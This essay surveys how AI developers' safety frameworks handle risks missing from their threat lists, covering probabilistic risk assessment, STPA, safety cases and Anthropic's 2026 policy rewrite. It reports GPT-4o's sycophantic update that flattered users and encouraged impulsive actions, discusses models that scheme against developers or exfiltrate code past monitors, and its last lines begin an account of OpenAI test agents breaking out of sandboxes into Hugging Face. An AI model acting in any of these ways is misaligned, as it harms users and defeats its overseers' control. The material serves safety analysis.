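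Safeguard tests still depend on the list of threats. The ASL-3 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 initially dealt only with biological ones. The company concentrated on biology and ran no chemical evaluations of its own, relying on the British and American government institutes for analysis of chemical risks. In May 2025, anyone seeking a biological-weapons jailbreak had to get past a system that outsiders had spent months attacking, while chemical-weapons requests faced the model's ordinary training to refuse and Anthropic's other, less specialised protections.

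## 2024 to 2025: The objection that the lists leave out unforeseen harms

In April 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, raised an objection that better tests of the listed threats would not answer. It reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies explained how they would identify particular risks and guard against them, but none explained how it would estimate the total risk of its work, including risks that nobody had thought of.

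Collman and his co-authors compare AI development to crossing a minefield. It helps to avoid the mines a detector finds and to build better detectors, but anyone crossing also needs some protection against the mines the detector misses. They found that AI development largely lacks such protection. They also believe that building superintelligence with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster, though their objection does not depend on that view.

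They cite older industries such as nuclear power as models, where they say redundant protections often make even several unprecedented failures recoverable. Three Mile Island supports this claim, since the containment withstood a sequence of events that nobody had designed it for, but at Fukushima a single tsunami disabled most of the redundant equipment at once.

### Anthropic and persuasion

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy contained two passages that are hard to reconcile. In one, the company recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but wrote that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". In the other, it undertook to make a compelling case that no threat model it was leaving unevaluated carried "a substantial amount of risk". (A threat model here is much the same as a threat scenario.)

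Collman and colleagues call extreme persuasion an obvious counterexample to that case. They argue that Anthropic could have justified leaving persuasion out if it had estimated that the chance of a resulting catastrophe was below some stated figure, but that not understanding the danger was no reason to leave it out.

On one reading, Anthropic did not contradict itself. The commitment appears in its instructions for mapping the threats behind each capability threshold. It may have meant only that the biological-weapons evaluations, for example, should not neglect any important route to a biological weapon. Persuasion had no threshold, so the commitment would not have applied to it. But on this reading, Anthropic had not promised to make a case about any danger without a threshold.

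Even on the broad reading, a company could keep the promise and leave a large risk unexamined, because the promise covered threat models one at a time. Suppose a company has overlooked 225 routes to catastrophe, each with a one-in-50,000 chance per year. No single route looks substantial, but their combined chance is about 0.0045 per year, or once in 222 years. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not promise to show that its unevaluated threats were insubstantial taken together.

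Google DeepMind's method can miss a route to harm for a different reason. The company bases its thresholds on the assumption that each harm requires a single minimal set of capabilities, but Collman and colleagues doubt that this is always true. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has the practical knowledge of an experienced biologist, because it can learn whatever skill it lacks, or because it can plan and delegate well enough to get others to do the work. Evaluators who tested only for biological knowledge could pass a model that was dangerous in one of the other ways.

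Meta considered a threat only if it could identify a causal pathway to a catastrophe and simulate a scenario along that pathway. Collman and colleagues accept that failing to find a pathway is some evidence that none exists, but they object that Meta treated this failure as conclusive.

### What a passed evaluation leaves open

A reassuring result can mislead if evaluators underestimate an ability they test or do not test the ability that matters. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* discussed both problems in December 2024.

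Its example of an underestimated ability comes from cybersecurity. In one set of tests on a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first score, though accurate, had greatly understated the model's ability.

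Evaluators can reduce this kind of error by working harder. To assess misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They have advantages such as access to a version without safety training, though they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model's weights. Working harder does not help with an ability they never thought to test. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that its evaluators had not imagined.

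The paper leaves a role for evaluations, because their results can help governments decide when to act, but it concludes that they should not be the main means of ensuring safety. Both critiques come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although Collman and colleagues wrote in their own names. The agreement between the critiques is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

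### How much the unlisted share matters

A short calculation shows what is at stake. Let L be the annual risk of catastrophe from the listed scenarios, and let u be the share of all risk that lies outside the list. The listed scenarios then account for a share of 1 − u, which gives:

total risk = L ÷ (1 − u)

Suppose that L is 0.0005, or one in 2,000 per year, and that u is 0.9. The total is then 0.005, or one in 200, and the unlisted part is 0.0045, the same as the combined risk from the 225 overlooked routes. If the company halves the listed risk and nothing else changes, the total falls by only 5%, to 0.00475.

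The table repeats the calculation for other values of u, with L still at 0.0005.

| Share of risk outside the list (u) | Total annual risk | Reduction in the total from halving the listed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00056 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Reactor analysts can compare their estimates with decades of operating history, including several core meltdowns, but AI has little comparable history. Capability evaluations do not provide L either, because they measure what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for harm.

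As with reactors, a high value of u would not prove that a list was bad, since halving the listed risk in the example raises u from 90% to about 95%. It also would not settle where the company should work next. Halving the listed risk removes 0.00025 from the total. An equal reduction outside the list would require removing about 5.6% of the unlisted risk, which might be easy or impossible depending on whether anyone knew where to start.

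The calculation also assumes that work on the listed threats does nothing about unlisted ones, but some safeguards reduce both. Better security for a model's weights, for example, protects against every kind of misuse that begins with a stolen copy, while a filter that blocks only questions about biological weapons has little effect on other threats. A large or unknown u is a reason to prefer the broader safeguards.

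### Estimating risk or measuring capability

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the risk from harms not on their lists, even if the estimate is a guess. For example, a company could say that it sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. They argue that this would be far more informative than saying nothing, because a 20% chance has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance.

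*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why developers have relied on capability thresholds instead. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The paper describes such limits as better in principle, because capability is only a rough proxy for harm. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

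But someone has to estimate the risk before comparing it with the limit, and this is hard for AI because there is little incident data and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about likely attackers. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would force it to delay a release. To counter this incentive, the paper suggests having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. Overall, it recommends defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

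The early history of reactor regulation supports this caution. The AEC's 1965 accident estimates varied so widely that officials could have defended almost any decision by choosing among them. The *Reactor Safety Study* was more useful because it divided the risk into parts and compared them. An estimate for all unforeseen harms has no parts to compare, so a company could take it as a reason to be modest but not use it to decide where to look.

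The case for capability thresholds also mostly doesn't answer the objection that the lists are incomplete. It supports measuring capability, but a company can measure capability very well in three areas and neglect a fourth. The paper accepts that early risk models may have to concentrate on a few key scenarios.

Its account of American rocket launches shows that a limit on total risk works only when the main dangers are known. Regulators knew the three main dangers of a launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each, and later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer that added up its limits for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would not know how much of the total risk it had covered.

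### Searching beyond the list

OpenAI's research categories partly answer this objection. They let the company work on a danger, such as a model that copies itself, before it can reliably test for that danger. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of each category and can recommend changes to the framework. Anthropic's policy offered less on persuasion, as the company said only that it was consulting experts.

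However, every research category already has a name, so the arrangement helps with dangers that people have recognised but cannot yet measure. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had also promised to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcomed the acknowledgement that such risks might exist but thought the promise insufficient, because an unknown risk can cause harm before the search finds it, just as a scorpion can kill an explorer who does not know that scorpions exist.

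OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and did not make it a research category. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of them needed societal solutions. The company said it would continue to study persuasion and investigate influence campaigns, but outside the framework.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) goes further towards meeting the objection. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

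Developers who follow the Code must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must take account of incidents and near misses, and draw on examples that include public mental health and the concentration of power. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios, run evaluations and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours". Before release, developers must justify the conclusion that each identified risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability.

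The Code also avoids the problem with OpenAI's rule that a tracked danger must be measurable. If measurable levels do not suit a risk outside the specified four, the developer may set other criteria for accepting it.

The effect of these measures will depend on how strictly the Commission applies them. A developer may express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". The open-ended testing is meant to improve understanding of risks the developer has already identified, so it might find new ones only by accident. The Code covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that this excludes harm from a model's manner rather than its abilities.

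Someone also needs time to look for new risks. The independent experts who led the drafting warned that staff at the Commission's AI Office faced constant urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan developments at the frontier of AI. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They blamed workload and incentives rather than the list of four risks, but the list can also draw attention away from new risks.

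OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026, describes how the company meets the Code and California's law. OpenAI now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is part of what Collman and colleagues had asked for. The framework also lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The framework defines the risks it covers as "foreseeable and material", which still excludes unforeseen ones.

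### Missing from the list, or neglected because of it?

An omission shows that a list is incomplete, but not that the list drew attention away from the missing danger. Records of how staff spent their time before and after a danger was added to or removed from a list would be direct evidence of this effect. A case in which colleagues gave someone's concern less weight because it was not on the list would also help.

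*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of omissions. It compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with an MIT catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 published AI risks into 24 categories. The framework prioritized evaluating risks in only three categories, called for research in three more, and did neither for the other 18. Even within the category that includes weapons, it did not call for tests of whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or high explosives.

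The 21 missing categories, 87.5% of the total, do not give a reliable estimate of u, because the categories are not equally dangerous and several of them, such as competition between developers, are not abilities that anyone could test in a model. The sorting also takes judgement. For example, Coggins and colleagues matched OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement partly to a category called "governance failure".

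Their count also describes a policy document, not what OpenAI's staff did. They note that OpenAI tested two models that year for hallucination, bias, deception and other problems outside the framework. And because the catalogue comes from published work, it contains only risks that somebody has already foreseen. The study is good evidence that the framework is narrow, as OpenAI intended, but it shows little about unforeseen harms or diverted attention.

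An incident in the same month as the new framework comes closer to showing diverted attention. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made its responses too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

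OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

Before launch, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch evaluations tracked this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model.

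People at OpenAI could therefore have examined the problem, and some had begun to. Its absence from the formal list also appears to have mattered. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI wrote that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. Similarly, regulators gave the relief valve at Three Mile Island less scrutiny because it was not labelled "safety-related".

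The case is also limited as evidence. OpenAI did not say that work on weapons or cyberattacks had taken staff away from sycophancy, and it gave no figures for how staff spent their time. A company with no list of catastrophic risks might also have trusted popular approval over a few testers' unease. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework nine days before the release is a poor explanation, because the lack of a sycophancy test was an older problem and nothing in the company's account connects the two. The harm OpenAI described, including possible effects on mental health, was also far less severe than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that its framework is meant to prevent. The incident supports a weaker version of the attention claim, that a concern without a formal test is less likely to stop a launch.

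OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Reactor regulators had often done something similar, writing a rule for the accident that had just happened. The company also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. That promise covers more than the new evaluations, because testers can report a problem without first designing a test for it.

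## 2025 to early 2026: Methods for finding scenarios missing from the list

OpenAI's promise to let a tester's unease block a launch helps only after a model exists and someone has noticed something odd. Engineers in older industries also search for dangers before anything has gone wrong. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers tried three of these engineers' methods on AI: probabilistic risk assessment, systems-theoretic process analysis, and safety cases that record the reasons they might be wrong.

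A search for missing scenarios may find a new route to a harm that is already on the list, or a kind of harm that is not on it. The accident at Three Mile Island took an unexpected route to a familiar harm, core damage, which the design basis existed largely to prevent. OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering version of GPT-4o did not cover flattery, though researchers already knew of that harm. A method that only brings such known harms to a company's attention would still be useful.

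### Probabilistic risk assessment without a parts list

An analyst drawing an event tree for a reactor can start from its pipes, pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can break a modern AI model into components with known failure rates, and that retraining can change how it behaves. They start instead from four categories of what they call aspects:

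- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning what the system's connections and surroundings let it do, such as use the internet
- impact domains, where harm is felt, from a person's finances to an ecosystem

Each category branches into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors must add their own. They also need a description of the system, its uses and its safeguards, along with any test results.

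The assessors take one aspect at a time. They imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people want. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects. Knowledge of cybersecurity, for instance, matters more in a system with privileged access to a network.

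The assessors then turn each idea into a chain of events, working forwards from the aspect or backwards from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers questions from a store of documents and can add outside documents to it. Someone plants a misleading document, the system later relies on it, and private data go to the wrong person.

For each chain, the assessors choose one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with the help of reference points such as deaths and economic damage. They also choose one of nine levels of likelihood over a stated period. For misuse, a simplified calculation is:

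P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

In the document example, the system can certainly take in outside documents, so the first probability is 1. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that someone plants a harmful document within a year, and that tests suggest such a document gets past the filters and causes a leak 30% of the time. The result is 1 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. That falls in the highest likelihood level, which runs from about 10% to 50%. The levels are deliberately wide because a precise probability for something that has never happened would be misleading.

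A spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into a risk score from 0 to 9 and produces a report card with the highest score for each group of aspects. If team members disagree widely, they compare their assumptions, estimate again and keep the highest remaining estimate.

Using the highest score prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, but it also means the report card does not add risks together. Suppose the assessors found all 225 of the overlooked routes in the earlier example, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The headline score would be the same as if they had found one. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so it would show all 225. This is close to what Collman and colleagues had asked companies to provide, though readers would have to estimate the total risk themselves.

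In 2025 the spreadsheet was an early version undergoing its first user tests. Specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed it and particularly liked how it breaks complicated scenarios into steps. They also wanted exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates before starting. These comments are evidence that experts find the method sensible, but not that it finds dangers in real models that other methods miss.

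The method's main weakness is its dependence on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples in front of them, and that the method cannot fully deal with dangers nobody has imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a related warning that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading impression of completeness. Even the *Reactor Safety Study*, which had a full list of equipment to work from, missed the scenario in which operators turned off working pumps.

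This method is the most likely of the three to add a new kind of harm to a company's list, because its impact domains extend well beyond weapons and cyberattacks. Assessors using it on GPT-4o would have had to consider how a system could hurt users by failing to do what they need, and might have thought of flattery. But somebody wrote the categories in advance, so the method is better at finding harms that a company has neglected than harms that nobody has thought of.

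### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. People and machines give commands, receive information about the results and decide what to do next. A command that is wrong for the situation can cause harm even if every component works as designed. Engineers already use STPA in aviation, railways and defence.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned will not accept, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, what each controls and what information comes back. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for one command at Three Mile Island and one at an AI company.

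| How the command could be unsafe | Cut back the emergency water | Shut down an AI system that may be leaking data |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The pressuriser fills and operators may lose control of the pressure | The leak continues |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The core loses water faster than the pumps replace it | Staff lose a useful system although nothing has leaked |
| Someone gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Operators cut the flow before they have closed the leak | The data have gone before the shutdown |
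| Someone keeps it in force for the wrong length of time | The flow stays low while the core is uncovered | The system stays off long after staff have fixed the problem |

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. For example, the person giving it may misunderstand the situation or have conflicting goals. This produces a set of loss scenarios, each traceable to a particular loss, which engineers can use to write safety requirements.

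The operators at Three Mile Island worried about the error in the first row and made the errors in the other three. An analyst using STPA in 1978 would have had to consider whether cutting back the water could do harm. The analyst might still have answered wrongly, because the right answer depended on knowing that the gauge could rise while the core was losing water. But an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox did know this, and the analysis would have had a place to record it.

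In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method of identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it and might send confidential code outside. Other models monitor the agent and a person checks suspicious work, an arrangement for which Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case earlier in 2025. Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18 and traced four unsafe commands back to possible causes.

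The analysis spelled out several causes that the sketch had not. Security staff might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished and the staff lack the authority to insist. A safeguard might fail unnoticed because nobody checks that it worked. The person reviewing the agent's output might be swayed by the agent. A capability evaluation could help with the last cause by testing how persuasive the agent is, but it would not show who has the authority to order a shutdown.

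This is modest evidence that STPA finds more than ordinary threat modelling. Korbak and colleagues had not tried to be exhaustive, the system existed only on paper, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The pilot that the paper recommends would be a fairer test. One or two people at a company would analyse a real system, compare their results with those of existing methods, and record the cost. Google has done something similar for the reliability of its services, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if corrected earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

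Mylius also expects AI models to take over more of the work, since the analysis consists of many small, well-defined tasks. That would make the analysis cheaper, but a company would need some independent check when the model doing the analysis is similar to the one being analyzed.

STPA's main weakness as a way to find unlisted dangers is that the analyst has to specify the losses at the start. All six in this study were losses to the AI company, such as stolen research, damaged reputation and legal trouble. A fuller analysis could include losses to other people, but only if the analyst thought to add them. Mylius suggests that following a scenario to its consequences might point to a new area of risk, but in the worked example the hazards came from an existing threat model, and the analysis found new ways they could arise.

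New routes to an accident are still worth finding, because the operators at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were unprepared for the routes by which their cores melted.

### A safety case and the reasons it might be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The owner of the coastal plant might argue that the emergency generators will keep running through a 5-metre flood because the wall is 6 metres high. A defeater is a reason such an argument might be wrong, for example that water could reach the generators from the burst main behind the wall. The owner can disprove the defeater, change the plant, or accept the remaining risk and explain why.

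Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument had two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation.
- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

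If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined whether the premises were true. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed the review method, Assurance 2.0, with John Rushby.

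The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, so that they would not all adopt the same view. They worked out how the model might cause harm, searched the argument for defeaters, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. In one, they argued that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence about the organisation and processes that produced it.

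The reviewers cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. In each case, a single change went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks did not stop it.

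CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike failure clearly contradicts Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a model that set out to cause such a failure would still have to get the harmful change accepted, which might take some concealment. But the example shows that a model could cause severe harm by mistake, which the safety case did not clearly cover.

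On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much the test results should change a reader's mind. The usual measure is a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(the model fails the tests, if it lacks the ability) ÷ P(the model fails the tests, if it has the ability)

Suppose, using invented numbers, a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time. If the tests are good, a model with the ability might fail only 5% of the time, so the ratio of the two failure rates is 19. A reader who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would, after seeing the model fail, be 95% sure that it lacks the ability. But if the tests are narrow, or a capable model might fail them deliberately, a model with the ability might fail 60% of the time. The ratio would then drop to about 1.6, and the reader would be only 61% sure.

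Barrett and colleagues did not publish their own figures because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The two people who did this work found it useful for their own understanding but could not use its output directly.

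The reviewers relied on the published paper and had little access to Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and some of the analysis they found missing may exist inside the company. They also called the paper unusually explicit about its reasoning and possible flaws, which helped them criticise it in such detail.

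The reviewers found new routes to severe harm by searching for defeaters inside the argument, and they found wider gaps by questioning its scope. The company's framework had thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment, but not for combinations such as a malicious user working with a scheming model. It also left out mistakes and interactions between several AI systems. These categories were already known, but the decision had omitted them. Google DeepMind had itself discussed mistakes and multi-agent risks in its 2025 paper on technical safety.

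### Which hazards belong in the case?

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that safety cases for AI have departed too far from older practice. In other industries, engineers begin by identifying hazards, and they log each one and the action taken on it from the first design until the system goes out of use. They build the safety case from that log. In much of the AI work, people instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests did not find dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as one part of the evidence.

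Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear how to choose which hazards to include. A model with a badly specified goal could cause anything from mild annoyance to a catastrophe. If a safety case covers only harm above a threshold, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, it is unclear whether the bad goal counts as a hazard until someone knows how much damage it could do. Flattery by a chatbot can harm people but may never reach the threshold, in which case it is left out. Feakins and colleagues ask who should make these choices, especially if a regulator will later judge the result.

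Without a sound process, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Defeaters carry the same risk because a developer can choose to list only the objections it knows how to answer, though outside review makes this harder.

The York proposal does not solve the problem of unlisted harms. Its worked example covers two hazardous events, deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both of which were already prominent in AI safety research. Someone still has to raise a concern before it can enter a hazard log. The log then makes it easier to see what happened to the concern, which could have helped the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox.

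### Anthropic moves from fixed safeguards to argued reports

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it relies much more on argument. The old policy attached a set of safeguards to each capability level, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to the catastrophe in question.

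The company also began to publish Risk Reports, which describe a model's capabilities, the threat scenarios and the safeguards together. Each report assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, note that the reports are due every three to six months and also cover models used only inside the company if these add significant risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, non-binding goals.

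Anthropic had several reasons for the change. The danger to society depends on every developer, and Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. A further reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

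The new approach lets a developer use whatever evidence fits the case. For a model that might sabotage its developer's work, an early argument could rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. Later arguments could rely on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's behaviour. The equivalent at the coastal plant would be to require the owner to show that the generators will keep running, instead of requiring a 6-metre wall. The owner could then move the generators uphill, which would protect them from the burst main as well as the sea.

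But a fixed limit is easier for outsiders to check. Anyone could compare Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 with the stated limit of 2.8. Readers of a Risk Report have to judge an entire argument, parts of which the company may have removed for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good assessment. A fixed limit also helps employees who want to delay a release, because they can point to a number instead of having to win a debate with colleagues who want to launch.

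The pause commitment was less firm than many people believed, because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think being open about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, and they point out that existing safeguards stayed in place. They still worry that the new reports rely on the company's own account. The policy requires outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances, although METR reviewed part of one later in 2026.

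The policy allowed more freedom in how to argue, but its list of dangers was still limited. By July 2026 it had four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by models in important positions, and the automation of research. The February rewrite had added sabotage. It had also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why. A company could argue well about all four thresholds and still overlook a danger outside them.

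### Can an argument have a pass mark?

A regulator can give operators some freedom in how they argue that a plant is safe and still set fixed limits that the plant must meet. A reactor owner who chooses the NRC's realistic method of analysing a cooling accident must still meet the acceptance criteria. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain, where nuclear operators write safety cases, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", while a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

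Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its unilateral commitment to stronger ones at higher capability levels, and did not replace that commitment with a fixed limit on risk. It still uses some numbers to help decide when it needs a strong argument, but not to judge whether the argument is good enough. For example, one sign that a model has reached the threshold for automated research is that AI progress doubles in speed for reasons likely to include automation. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by efficiency), a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

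Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether anyone could apply a British-style limit to AI. In their literature survey, they sort unsolved problems by whether they arise because researchers disagree, because AI does not fit established risk management, or because organisations are not doing what people already agree they should. The second group includes how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm and how to identify events that have never happened. Databases of past AI incidents are of limited help in identifying such events because they depend largely on voluntary reports and favour events that attract publicity.

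Researchers also disagree about how to judge safeguards that have little record of real use. This affects all three search methods. An assessor needs the probability that a filter will work, an STPA analyst needs to know whether a proposed control would work, and the writer of a safety case needs evidence that the control works. A company that finds a missing scenario may therefore have no reliable way to tell whether it has dealt with it.

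Some gaps can be closed with less research. Ziosi and colleagues classify the neglect of deployment conditions, such as which tools a model can use and how people work with it, as a failure to apply existing knowledge. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The company could settle that question without new science, and the answer would change which scenarios the reviewers needed to consider.

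## Summer and autumn 2026: What the evaluations caught and missed

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. The company had listed cyberattacks as a threat since 2023, and its evaluations flagged the danger before any customer had the model.

Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

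The company based its conclusion on a few days of test results and experts' assessments, and announced it the day after reaching it. As Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, it acted because it could not rule out that the model had the capability.

OpenAI isolated its testing environments more strictly, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened security for the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also set up monitors to read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) whenever Astra acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Government agencies and selected safety organisations were also to test the model.

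In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified the safeguards. The August pause was narrower than the promised halt, but OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

The episode supports the certification claim better than Claude Opus 4 did, because the results changed how the company could develop the model as well as how it could release it. But the tests were not solely responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, Astra and a break-in that the company's own agents committed in July while it was evaluating them.

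### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. The OpenAI agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's research network, and that service could reach the internet.

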